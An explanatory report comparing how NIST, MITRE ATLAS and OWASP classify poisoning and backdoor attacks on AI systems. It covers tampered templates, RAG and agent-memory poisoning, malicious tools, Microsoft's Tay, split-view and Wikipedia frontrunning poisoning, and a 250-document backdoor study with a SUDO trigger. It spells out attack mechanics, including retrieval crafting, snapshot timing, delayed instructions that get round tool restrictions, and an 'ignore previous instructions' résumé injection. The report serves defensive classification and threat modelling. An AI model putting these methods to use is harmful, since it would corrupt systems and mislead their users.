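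NIST's 2025 taxonomy has no clear place for this attack, because the attacker controls none of the training data and changes no parameters. One could stretch supply-chain model poisoning to cover it, since that category includes malicious code in a supplier's component, but NIST's examples concern training. OWASP's AI Exchange comes closer with *runtime model poisoning*, which means manipulating a model or its input and output logic, and a template is input logic. But the AI Exchange lists this threat among attacks on running systems, and the template was already corrupt when the company downloaded the file.

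The word "invoice" works as a trigger, so the company would reasonably say that the model file has a backdoor. This backdoor involves neither data poisoning nor model poisoning in the strict sense, which is a good reason not to define backdoors as a kind of poisoning. ATLAS avoids the problem by listing template tampering alongside Poison AI Model rather than under it.

### Keeping the categories apart or merging them

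The best reason to keep the categories separate is that the wrong label can lead to the wrong repair. Restoring a backup of the model undoes an edit to the weights, but after data poisoning it may bring the backdoor back, because the backup was trained on the same emails. If someone tampered with the template, the company only needs to replace it, and retraining the model would waste money.

Prevention differs too. Google says that signing a model protects users only if the training infrastructure is trustworthy. Even then, if honest staff sign a model trained on a doctored collection of emails, the signature will be valid and the backdoor will still be there. Checking where the emails came from might prevent this, but it wouldn't have stopped PoisonGPT.

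The best argument for merging the categories is that the people who discover a problem often can't find out how it arose. A company that downloads a model with a backdoor may have no access to the training data or to the people who trained it. Vassilev and colleagues describe methods that inspect a finished model for a backdoor and then try to repair it by pruning, which removes parts of the network, or by further training. These methods can work whether the backdoor came from poisoned data or edited weights. Another precaution is to treat any model as untrusted and limit the damage its outputs can do, which also helps against a corrupt template.

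A broad category also covers attacks that nobody foresaw. OWASP's 2026 wording refers to model artifacts, so it can cover template tampering without a new entry. MITRE had to add an entry, and NIST's published index has no suitable one.

Merging the categories makes the most sense when a team first notices a model misbehaving, and less sense as the team learns more. LLM05:2026 is a reasonable label for the first report. Before anyone retrains or replaces the model, the team should try to find out whether the attacker changed the data, the weights or something else in the file. If it can't, it should record the cause as unknown, because guessing AML.T0020 could add a training-data attack that never happened to the statistics.

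## Whether tampering with retrieved documents, memory and tools counts as poisoning

Many attacks that security teams call "poisoning" corrupt only the input to a trained model, such as a document, a saved note or a tool's output. These attacks fall outside the strict definition of data poisoning, and the frameworks classify them differently.

OWASP's *4. Runtime conventional security threats*, part of the AI Exchange, describes a typical case in which several customer support agents share a store of product knowledge. An attacker submits a support request containing an invented return policy, and one agent saves a summary of it in the store. Other agents then quote the policy to customers until someone finds and removes the entry. Bad data has caused a lasting fault, as in a poisoning attack, but the model has not changed.

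### How a planted document gets into an answer

Retrieval systems that use embeddings, also called vectors, compare the question's numbers with each document's and give the model the best matches. One common measure of the match multiplies the numbers in pairs and adds the results:

> score = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + …

Here the q values are the question's numbers and the d values are the document's. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough for an example. Suppose a customer asks how long they have to return a laptop, and the question's vector is (0.8, 0.6):

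| Document | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's page, which opens with the same question | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.00 |
| The company's real return policy | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| The company's delivery page | (0, 1) | 0.60 |

If the system passes on only the best match, the model receives only the attacker's page. Adding a million documents on other subjects would not change this, because they would all score lower. In the toy spam filter, by contrast, training on 100 times as much mail raised the number of junk emails the attacker needed from 31 to 3,001.

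Zou and colleagues tested this kind of attack in PoisonedRAG, a 2024 experiment. For each question, they chose a false answer and produced five texts to support it. Each text had one part that made the system retrieve it and another that led the model to the false answer. In the simplest version, the first part was a copy of the question, and a language model wrote the second. When they added these texts to a database of millions, the model gave the false answer about 90% of the time.

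The standard set-up gave the model five texts to read, so the planted texts could fill all five places. The result also depends on the attacker knowing the question in advance. This limits the attack, although a shop's customers ask many predictable questions.

An attacker who can write to the database can also change the vectors and leave the text alone. Changing the real policy's vector to (0, 1) would lower its score from 0.96 to 0.60, and the system might stop retrieving it. Someone who read the documents would find nothing wrong. OWASP's 2025 poisoning entry covers this case more clearly than it covers a false document, because its definition refers to embedding data.

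### The case for one category

In the AI Exchange's guidance on development, OWASP argues that companies use both retrieved documents and training data to control a model's behaviour, so the security controls for training data should also apply to the documents.

The company in the example could teach its support agents the return policy by fine-tuning a model on the policy document or by placing the document in the shared store. Either way, someone who altered the document beforehand would corrupt the answers, so the company would want to know who wrote it, who changed it and when. OWASP recommends keeping such a record for every entry in an agent's memory, including its source, the time it was written and the agent or session that wrote it.

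Both kinds of attack can also have lasting effects, which is why MITRE lists both under Persistence. Invicti points out that an injected instruction saved in memory or in a document collection outlasts the session and can affect every later interaction that reads from the same store.

### The case for separate categories

The main argument for separating tampering with retrieved documents from poisoning of training data is that a company can delete a bad document but usually has to retrain or replace a model that learned from one. OWASP's 2025 poisoning entry relies on this difference when it recommends storing user-supplied information in a vector database, so that developers can change it without retraining the model.

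Tampered documents and poisoned weights are also detected differently. A retrieval log can show which document the model had read when it gave a wrong answer, but there is no such record for an answer that comes from the weights. Testing the model before release might reveal poisoned weights, but it can't reveal a document that someone plants after release.

But deleting the document may not be enough. In the support example, deleting the attacker's original request would leave the agent's summary in the shared store. In what MITRE calls False RAG Entry Injection (AML.T0071), the attacker writes a fake document inside a regular one, sometimes with its own title, author and date, and the model treats it as a separate search result. Monitoring tools may miss the fake document, and to delete it, staff have to find the regular document that contains it, because the database has no separate entry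 for the fake one.

OWASP acknowledges that telling legitimate memory updates from malicious ones is still difficult at scale. It recommends restricting who can write to each part of the memory and keeping a permanent log of changes so that investigators can reconstruct what an agent remembered at an earlier date.

A single category therefore makes sense when a company is deciding who may add or change data, but separate categories are better when something has gone wrong, because investigators need to know whether to search the document store or replace the model.

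The classification also depends on what a planted document contains. *Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Ward and Harguess, 2025) lists prompt injection and data poisoning as separate threats to retrieval systems. One practical way to separate them is by whether the document contains instructions or only false information. A filter that looks for commands might catch "ignore all previous instructions", but it isn't designed to catch a false statement that customers have 400 days to return a laptop.

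### NIST has no entry for a poisoned knowledge base

In their 2025 index, Vassilev and colleagues list data poisoning (NISTAML.013) and indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) separately, but they have no entry for tampering with the documents a model retrieves. They limit poisoning to the training stage, so indirect prompt injection is the closest entry.

Suppose an attacker edits a public wiki page that one company uses to train a model and another company's assistant retrieves to answer a question. Under NIST's rule, only the first company has suffered data poisoning, even though the same edit affected both. The rule is useful because the first company has to fix its model, while the second only has to deal with the page.

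NIST's entry for indirect prompt injection, NISTAML.015, fits a page with hidden instructions well. It fits a page that only states a false return policy less well, because the term normally refers to planted instructions. An analyst who reads the entry broadly could still use it for the false policy and note that the page contained no instructions.

The index lists indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy. An analyst can therefore record whether a planted document made the assistant useless, made it give the answer the attacker wanted or made it reveal confidential information.

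The 2025 edition's section on agent security takes up less than a page. The November 2026 draft has a separate index for attacks on agents, so a later final edition may include a more precise identifier for attacks on an agent's memory. Until then, NISTAML.015 is also the closest match for a false note that enters the memory through an email or web page.

### ATLAS has a technique for each thing the attacker corrupts

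MITRE uses the word "poisoning" broadly but gives these attacks different identifiers from Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020):

| Technique | What the attacker corrupts | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) | Data that a retrieval system indexes | Demonstrated |
| AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080) | An agent's memory or its current conversation | Demonstrated |
| AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099) | A data source that an agent reaches through a tool | Feasible |
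| AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110) | The tool itself | Realized |

A team that counted every technique with "poisoning" in its name would therefore mix attacks on training with attacks on finished systems.

An analyst using ATLAS can classify the same attack as both poisoning and prompt injection. RAG Poisoning covers planting a document that contains either false information or instructions. If the document contains instructions, the analyst can also add the technique for indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001).

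ATLAS also has entries for preparing an attack. Gather RAG-Indexed Targets (AML.T0064) covers finding out which sources a system searches, for instance by asking it questions and noting what it cites. Retrieval Content Crafting (AML.T0066) covers writing a document that the system will retrieve for particular questions. The attacker's page about laptop returns would fit the second entry even before it reached the company's database.

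Context poisoning has two sub-techniques. The memory sub-technique (AML.T0080.000) exploits a common feature that lets users ask an assistant to remember their preferences. Hidden text in an email could get the assistant to save a note that influences later sessions. The thread sub-technique (AML.T0080.001) affects a single conversation, which can be long and involve several people. If an agent takes part in a company's group chat, a malicious message from one member can change how it responds to the others.

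Some agents can't use certain tools in any turn of a conversation in which they have read untrusted content. An attacker can get around this defence with an instruction that stays in the agent's context and takes effect only when the user makes another request, by which time the restriction may have ended. MITRE lists this technique as Delay Execution of LLM Instructions (AML.T0094).

The boundary between RAG Poisoning and AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning is less clear, because MITRE's definition of the latter includes knowledge bases and search indexes, which are also typical targets of the former. Suppose someone plants a false policy in a company's document store. If the system automatically searches the store for every question, RAG Poisoning is the natural choice. If an agent decides when to call a search tool, either entry could apply.

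MITRE grades the maturity of RAG Poisoning as "demonstrated" and that of AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning as only "feasible". But the same planted document might fit both, so the lower grade isn't evidence that an agent with a search tool is safer than an ordinary retrieval system.

### A sound tool with bad data, or a bad tool

MITRE distinguishes a harmless tool that returns corrupted data from a tool that is itself malicious. Suppose an AI support agent uses a tool to look up notes about a customer's order. If an attacker edits the notes in the company's database and the tool returns the edited notes, the attack is AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099). If the tool's maker has programmed it to alter the notes before returning them, the attack is AI Agent Tool Poisoning.

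The agent could receive the same words in both cases, so its conversation log won't show which one occurred. The company has to compare the tool's output with the database. If they match, it should correct the notes and find out who changed them. If they don't, it should stop using the tool.

This test is less useful when an outside supplier runs both the tool and the database. An exchange-rate supplier might enter false rates in its database, and its tool could then return them accurately. AML.T0099 could apply, because MITRE's definition includes data from third-party services. But the supplier presents the service as honest while using it to deceive, which better fits MITRE's description of a poisoned tool. If an intruder had entered the false rates without the supplier's knowledge, AML.T0099 would fit better, and the company could use the service again once the supplier corrected the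 rates.

On July 31, 2026, MITRE added three sub-techniques for the ways in which a tool can be malicious:

| Sub-technique | How the tool does harm | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Definition and Instructions (AML.T0110.000) | Its description contains instructions that mislead the model | Demonstrated |
| Implementation (AML.T0110.001) | Its code does something the user did not ask for | Realized |
| Runtime Response (AML.T0110.002) | It returns content designed to influence the model | Feasible |

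A malicious tool description can work even if the agent never uses the tool. An agent often reads the descriptions of all its tools before choosing one, so one tool's description can contain instructions about how to use another. A reviewer may miss these instructions because the user interface may show less of the description than the model receives.

An attack through a tool's code doesn't need to mislead the model. MITRE's example is an email tool that sends each message correctly but also sends a hidden copy to the attacker. Its references include a report of a malicious email tool that stole messages this way. Of the three sub-techniques, only the one covering tool code is graded "realized", so the parent technique's "realized" grade is not evidence that real attackers have used malicious tool descriptions or responses.

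The email tool is also the furthest of these cases from data poisoning. The agent's data is accurate, its model works properly, and its choice of tool is reasonable, so "poisoned" here means little more than "malicious". Checking the tool's code or monitoring where it sends messages might help, but screening documents or training data would not.

### OWASP spreads these attacks over several entries

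In the 2025 edition, a planted document could fall under three of OWASP's ten risks. The poisoning entry covered embedding data, and the prompt injection entry covered instructions hidden in outside content. The third, *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, dealt mainly with retrieval systems and listed data poisoning among its five risks.

An OWASP example shows how much the entries overlapped. A job applicant adds white text on a white background to a résumé, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and recommend the applicant. A retrieval system takes in the résumé, and the model later follows the hidden instruction. OWASP titles this scenario "Data Poisoning", although neither the attack nor the suggested defence involves training data. It is also a clear case of indirect prompt injection. The defence is to extract the text without its formatting, detect hidden content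 and check documents before adding them to the knowledge base.

The vector entry also covers problems other than poisoning, such as a database shared by several groups of users leaking one group's confidential documents to another. Poor access controls can cause such a leak and also let an attacker change documents, which is a practical reason to discuss leaks and poisoning together.

The 2026 edition keeps all three entries. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists poisoning and vector weaknesses as separate categories. According to Invicti, the vector entry fell from eighth place to ninth with no change in scope, while prompt injection now also covers instructions that persist in memory. The poisoning entry also covers retrieval, so the entries still overlap.

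A team can reduce it by agreeing on a rule. For example, the team could use LLM01 (Prompt Injection) when the planted text contains instructions, LLM05 (Data and Model Poisoning) when it contains only false information, and LLM09 (Vector and Embedding Weaknesses) only for faults in how the system stores, searches or restricts access to its data. Under this rule, the résumé would be LLM01 and the false return policy would be LLM05. If the attacker planted either one through a badly protected database, the team could add LLM09 to record the weakness that made the attack possible.

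OWASP's separate list for agents, first published in December 2025, includes Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06). In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of the entry says the central problem is that an agent carries untrusted input forward as well as processing it. This definition depends on what the agent keeps, so it applies whether the input contained instructions or false facts.

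*OWASP ASI06*, a guide by the security vendor PointGuard AI, says the ASI06 entry builds on the 2025 entries for prompt injection, poisoning and vector weaknesses. Its examples include malicious documents in a vector store, conversations shared between users, and gradual drift, in which many small false additions change what an agent treats as true. Drift is hard to catch by checking additions one at a time, because each may look harmless.

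The AI Exchange also distinguishes attacks by how long the bad content lasts. OWASP usually treats malicious text within a single session as prompt injection, unless the session saves it somewhere. It classifies corrupting a knowledge base or an agent's long-term memory as persistent memory poisoning, which it considers similar to data poisoning but lists as a threat to running systems. ATLAS has separate entries for document stores and agent memory, so an incident that OWASP classifies as persistent memory poisoning could need either ATLAS identifier.

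### Four attacks under the three frameworks

These are the closest matches for the main cases:

| Attack | NIST, 2025 | ATLAS, 2026.07 | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A document that an assistant retrieves contains a false return policy | .015, on a broad reading | AML.T0070 | LLM05:2026 or LLM09:2026 |
| A résumé contains hidden instructions | .015 | AML.T0070 and AML.T0051.001 | LLM01:2026 or LLM09:2026 |
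| An agent saves a malicious instruction from an email in its memory | .015 | AML.T0080.000 and AML.T0051.001 | LLM01:2026 and ASI06 |
| A supplier's email tool secretly copies messages to an attacker | No clear match | AML.T0110.001 | LLM04:2026 (Supply Chain) |

PoisonedRAG belongs in the first row, because its texts led the model to give false answers without changing its weights. Under NIST, the attack's goal would be an integrity violation, since the attackers chose the answers. In ATLAS, AML.T0066 would cover writing the texts and AML.T0070 placing them in the database. NIST's data poisoning entry is for attacks on training, though the word "poisoned" in the experiment's name would lead many people to file it there.

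An attack can also move from one category to another. Suppose the company in the support example fine-tunes its next model on past conversations, and 300 of them quote the invented return policy. The new model may learn the policy, in which case deleting the entry from the shared store will no longer be enough to remove it. If the attacker planned this, it is data poisoning in the strict sense, and AML.T0020 applies as well. If the attacker only wanted to mislead customers for a few days, the company has trained on the false policy by accident, but it still has to remove those conversations and retrain the model.

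## Three attacks on training data, each classified three ways

Three examples show how the frameworks classify attacks that aim to change what a model learns. The first is the corruption of Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. The other two are studies, one of how an attacker could get bad examples into datasets gathered from the web, and one of how many bad documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model.

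### Microsoft's Tay

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Two days later Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised for Tay's "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets", as Vanian reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016).

MITRE's case study of the incident, "Tay Poisoning" (AML.CS0009), names users of the message board 4chan as the attackers. Conversations could directly influence Tay, whereas earlier chatbots answered from scripts. The attackers coordinated to send it abusive tweets, Tay began to produce similar ones for other people, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. PromptRiskDB's copy of the case adds that the attackers used a "repeat after me" command to make Tay repeat whatever they typed, which skewed its dataset towards racist and offensive language.

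The command raises a doubt about the title, because a program that repeats a sentence on request hasn't learned anything. There are at least three ways in which Tay could have come to write abusive tweets:

- It echoed users who told it to.
- It saved users' messages and reused them in later conversations, as an agent with a memory might.
- Microsoft's system trained Tay on the messages, which changed the model itself.

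Only the third is data poisoning in the strict sense. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a Microsoft spokesperson blamed users who abused Tay's "commenting skills". That sounds like echoing. But eWeek also reports that Tay later generated offensive conversations of its own, and PromptRiskDB's copy describes Tay repeating such language unprompted to innocent users. Saved messages could explain this behavior, but echoing can't.

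Descriptions of how Tay learned are vague. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes Tay's website, which promised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it, making the experience "more personalized". Tay could have done that with saved notes about each user, without training. Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* comes closer to describing training, because it says Tay used people's responses to refine its conversational model. In Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), Lee wrote that a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability, but he didn't identify it. Users' messages very probably changed Tay's later behaviour, but it is uncertain whether they did so through training.

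NIST's classification depends on whether Tay trained on the tweets. If it did, the attack was data poisoning (.013) with an integrity goal, since the attackers got the kind of output they wanted. If Tay only reused saved messages, the attack falls outside NIST's definition of poisoning. Microsoft also took Tay offline, which the attackers may not have wanted. NIST's categories record what an attacker was trying to do, so this apparent loss of availability would have to go elsewhere in the report.

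In ATLAS, the skewed dataset fits Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020), and the offensive output fits a broad reading of Erode AI Model Integrity (AML.T0031). If Tay reused saved messages, the entry for tampering with an agent's memory (AML.T0080.000) would describe the mechanism better, although Tay was hardly an agent in the modern sense.

It is less obvious whether the attackers came in through Tay's data supply chain. A precedent is MITRE's case study of VirusTotal, a site where people share suspected malware. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee found that someone had uploaded many altered copies of one ransomware program. Most of the copies wouldn't run, but several security vendors began to classify them as that ransomware. MITRE records the uploads as AML.T0010.002, the supply-chain entry for data, and their effect as AML.T0020. The supply-chain label makes sense there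 because VirusTotal supplied data to those vendors, but it fits Tay poorly because users sent their messages directly to the chatbot.

OWASP lists the Tay case among the references for its 2025 poisoning entry, even though Tay is older than the large language models the list is about. LLM05:2026 would fit a similar case today whether the chatbot trained on messages or retrieved them, so the label wouldn't show which had happened.

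None of these poisoning labels records the harm to the people who received the abuse. ATLAS has separate entries for harm outside the AI system (AML.T0048), which MITRE uses in another case, where criminals sent fraudulent invoices. An analyst could add one of these entries to the Tay report.

### Buying expired domains

Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can already change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an attacker could gain that ability.

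The first is split-view poisoning, in which the person training a model gets different data from what the dataset's maintainer saw. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, because storage costs, privacy and copyright make it hard to distribute the pictures themselves. People who want the dataset download the pictures from those addresses, sometimes years after the maintainer made the list. If a domain's owner has stopped paying for it by then, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses.

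The attack is cheap. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the pictures in each dataset they priced, which is about 40,000 of the 408 million pictures listed in LAION-400M. A budget of $1,000 would buy at least 0.05% of LAION-400M and 0.61% of FaceScrub, a 2014 collection of faces. Older datasets are easier to poison because more of their domains have expired.

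To test whether such small shares matter, the team replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained an image classifier on it. The replaced pictures came from domains that were for sale. The attack made the classifier mislabel a chosen image 60% of the time. A second attack, also using 1,000 pictures, made a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsuitable more than 90% of the time.

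People were also still downloading the old lists. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of a picture. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs of such an attack and found none.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

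The second method, frontrunning poisoning, works on sites that anyone can edit. Developers usually copy Wikipedia from snapshots rather than from the live site. At the time of the study, Wikipedia made these snapshots twice a month. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, so a bad edit made at a random time would rarely end up in a training set. But an edit that is live when a snapshot is taken stays in it permanently.

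A snapshot of the English Wikipedia took nearly a day, and the software copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. An attacker could therefore estimate when it would reach a given article:

> t ≈ s + (t′ − s′)

Here s is when the new snapshot starts, s′ is when the previous one started, and t′ is when the previous one reached the article. If the software reached an article seven hours into the previous snapshot, it will probably reach it about seven hours into the new one. Carlini and colleagues found that most of these predictions were within about 30 minutes of their best estimate of the true time.

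The attacker has to edit early enough to be included in the snapshot but late enough that no volunteer undoes the edit first. About 32% of reversions took more than an hour, so the timing doesn't have to be exact. Allowing for both risks, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. For smaller editions, the median estimate was 8.2%, partly because shorter snapshots are easier to predict. In practice, limits on editing and blocked accounts would keep these percentages far lower. The team calculated the estimates from past records and made no edits.

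### What the maintainers fixed

Carlini and colleagues recommended publishing a cryptographic hash of every picture to defend against split-view poisoning. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the code. Someone who downloads a picture can recalculate the code and discard the picture if it doesn't match. Six of the datasets now publish hashes, and the team added an option for checking them in img2dataset, the most popular download tool.

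The check also rejects pictures that someone has merely resized or compressed. Of the 3.3 million pictures in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have rejected the other 1.8 million, most of them presumably harmless. Three large datasets released after the first version of the study don't include hashes.

Hashes wouldn't stop frontrunning, because a hash of a snapshot that already contains the bad edit will still match. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day and applying any corrections that trusted editors make in that time. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but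 Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots. Two years later, in May 2025, security agencies from several allied countries named frontrunning as a concern in joint guidance, according to Vectra AI.

### A route into the data is not a goal

NIST sorts attacks by goal, so it has no separate class for split-view or frontrunning poisoning. Both are ways to gain control of training data, and an attacker could use either to ruin a model, plant a backdoor or change one answer. The attack in the test where a classifier mislabelled one chosen image is classed as targeted poisoning (.024).

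Split-view poisoning also fits awkwardly with NIST's label limit, which means that the attacker can't choose the labels. The limit applies because the buyer of an expired domain can't change the captions. But in an ordinary clean-label attack, someone labels the poisoned example after the attacker has made it, so the label is usually correct. In split-view poisoning, the caption was written for the old picture, so the attacker can find an address captioned "cat" and put a picture of a dog there. This has much the same effect as label flipping.

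ATLAS records the attack's route better. Buying a domain belongs under Resource Development, the victim's download is AML.T0010.002, and training on the result is AML.T0020. The entry for publishing a poisoned dataset (AML.T0115.000) fits less well, because the attacker changes part of a dataset that someone else published. But MITRE's definition mentions distribution through "compromised data sources", which is probably broad enough to cover this case.

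The last two identifiers are the same for both methods, even though the methods need different defences. An analyst should therefore note how long the attacker controlled the source. The owner of a domain controls it for as long as they pay for it, while a Wikipedia vandal may control a page's content for only a few minutes.

OWASP's 2025 list is the only one of the three to name both methods in its main poisoning entry. It describes them as techniques that "exploit model training dynamics", which is misleading because both succeed or fail before training begins. A developer who took the wording literally might monitor the training run instead of checking the files. In the 2026 list, either method could go under LLM05 (Data and Model Poisoning) or LLM04 (Supply Chain).

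### 250 poisoned documents

Earlier studies of poisoned pre-training data assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under that assumption, poisoning a very large model would take an unrealistic number of documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number grows with model size.

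The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The standard training set had about 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion for the largest model. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double the standard amount of data, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

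Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack was meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish by its *perplexity*, which shows how hard a text is to predict:

> perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

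Here p is the probability that a language model gives to each token in the text. The perplexity would be 10 if every token had a probability of 1 in 10, and 500 if every token had a probability of 1 in 500. The team compared the perplexity of the text each model wrote with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

Perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

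This is quite unlike the toy spam filter, where the attacker needed more junk emails as the amount of mail grew. The trigger probably explains the difference. Legitimate emails also mention invoices, so each one weakens the attack, but ordinary web pages almost never contain SUDO in angle brackets, so adding clean text does little to counteract the poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples. If the trigger is the reason, the result may not apply to an attacker who wants to change what a model says about a common subject.

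The pattern did hold for other backdoors. The team continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whether these made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. Fine-tuning gave similar results. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for the language switch to work more than 80% of the time, whether the full set had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

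### Whether the backdoor lasts

Developers train a model further before releasing it, which can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued pre-training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly faded. They then imitated safety training by giving the models German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 almost eliminated it in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

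That test favored the defender, who knew what the backdoor did and trained directly against it. The team didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive realistic safety training, but they cite two studies from 2024 with mixed results. Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish backdoors survived further training but that most backdoors for bypassing safety rules did not. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were more persistent in larger models, though they had planted theirs after pre-training.

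Souly and colleagues also put the poisoned documents directly into the training data. Getting 250 documents into a dataset seems feasible, since Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia, or hundreds of thousands of articles. But a page that ends in hundreds of random tokens is easy to spot, and a volunteer or an automatic filter might well remove it. The experiment shows how few poisoned documents an attack needs, but it didn't test how often an attacker could get that many past such checks.

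### A backdoor that denies service

Souly and colleagues call the gibberish attack a denial-of-service backdoor. "Denial-of-service" describes the effect and "backdoor" the method, and recording both is difficult in each framework.

NIST's index for generative AI lists backdoor poisoning (.023) under integrity and privacy but not availability. It lists data poisoning (.013) under availability, but that entry doesn't mention a trigger. An analyst who wants to record both the trigger and the loss of availability needs both identifiers. If the trigger were something ordinary users type, such as a competitor's name, targeted poisoning (.024) would fit better.

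In ATLAS, AML.T0020 covers planting the backdoor and AML.T0043.004 covers using the trigger, although ATLAS labels the second for predictive AI only. Neither entry shows that the output was gibberish, so that has to go in the description of the step. Denial of AI Service (AML.T0029) doesn't apply, because MITRE defines it as flooding a system with requests or sending inputs that take a lot of computing power, and a model that writes gibberish is no slower than usual.

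In OWASP's list, the gibberish backdoor belongs under LLM05:2026, the same label as a backdoor that steals data. It doesn't belong under Unbounded Consumption, even though the 2023 edition called that risk Model Denial of Service, because the risk is about excessive use of a model's resources.

All three schemes would also give the same labels to the attack with 250 documents, which worked, and the attack with 100, which didn't. Given the experiment's results, the number of poisoned documents is a more useful figure for a backdoor than their share of the training data. A report that gives only a percentage could make a serious attack look negligible.

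### Two meanings of "integrity"

OWASP's 2025 entry calls data poisoning an integrity attack, while NIST divides it between integrity and availability attacks. Some of this disagreement is only about what "integrity" means. Data has integrity if nobody has improperly changed it, and a model's outputs have integrity if they are correct. OWASP mixes the two meanings by saying that tampering with the data makes the predictions less accurate.

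Either kind of integrity can fail without the other. In the experiment with 100 poisoned documents, someone had tampered with the data but the models still worked. Tay was closer to the opposite case, because its output was abusive even though its users had permission to write to it and the messages were exactly what they had sent. Hashes help with expired domains, but they would have been useless for Tay because there were no altered records to detect.

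If "integrity" refers to the data, OWASP and NIST don't disagree, even about the 2008 attack on spam filters, because OWASP classifies attacks by what the attacker damaged and NIST classifies them by what the attacker wanted.

If "integrity" refers to the model's outputs, NIST and OWASP still differ. NIST limits integrity violations to outputs that suit the attacker. If a model is wrong too often to be useful, NIST treats it as unavailable. OWASP's wording covers both cases as a loss of accuracy. MITRE's usage is closer to OWASP's, because Erode AI Model Integrity is about degrading a model's performance in general.

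*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning attacks, records the goal more precisely, with one column for whether an attack targets specific samples and another for whether it is meant to cause a specific error. The attack on the image classifier was specific in both respects, because it gave one chosen picture one chosen label. The gibberish backdoor affected only inputs with the trigger, but it didn't require any specific nonsense as output. It resembles an integrity violation in the first respect and an availability breakdown in the second, so it fits neither of NIST's groups well.

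These are the closest labels for the three cases, with the facts that an analyst would have to add:

| Attack | NIST, 2025 | ATLAS, 2026.07 | OWASP LLM list, 2026 | Facts to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Data poisoning (.013) with an integrity goal, if Tay trained on the tweets | AML.T0020, on the same condition, and AML.T0031 on a broad reading | LLM05, for a similar chatbot today | How the system reused messages; who received the abuse |
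| Split-view and frontrunning poisoning | Depends on the goal; targeted poisoning (.024) in the image test | AML.T0010.002 and AML.T0020 | LLM05 or LLM04 | Share of the data controlled; cost; how long the attacker controlled the source |
| Gibberish backdoor from 250 documents | Backdoor poisoning (.023), with data poisoning (.013) for the availability effect | AML.T0020, and AML.T0043.004 when someone uses the trigger | LLM05 | Number of documents; what the trigger does; whether the backdoor survived later training |

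## What the three schemes contribute to a threat model and where they mislead

A team writing a threat model has to work out in advance who might attack, how they would do it and what would stop them. It can't investigate what happened, as an analyst classifying a past attack such as the one on Tay can. Each scheme helps with a different part of the team's work.

Suppose an online shop takes an open-weight language model, one whose weights anyone can download, and fine-tunes it on 20,000 resolved support tickets. Each ticket contains a customer's message and a staff member's reply. The resulting assistant answers customers and can issue refunds of up to $100 without human approval. Every month the shop adds the latest tickets and fine-tunes the model again.

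### Deciding whether poisoning is in scope

OWASP's list is a good place to start, because the team can check its ten entries against the assistant in an afternoon. Data and Model Poisoning (LLM05:2026) applies because customers write part of the training data. Supply Chain (LLM04) applies because the assistant uses a downloaded model, and Excessive Agency (LLM03) applies because it can issue refunds.

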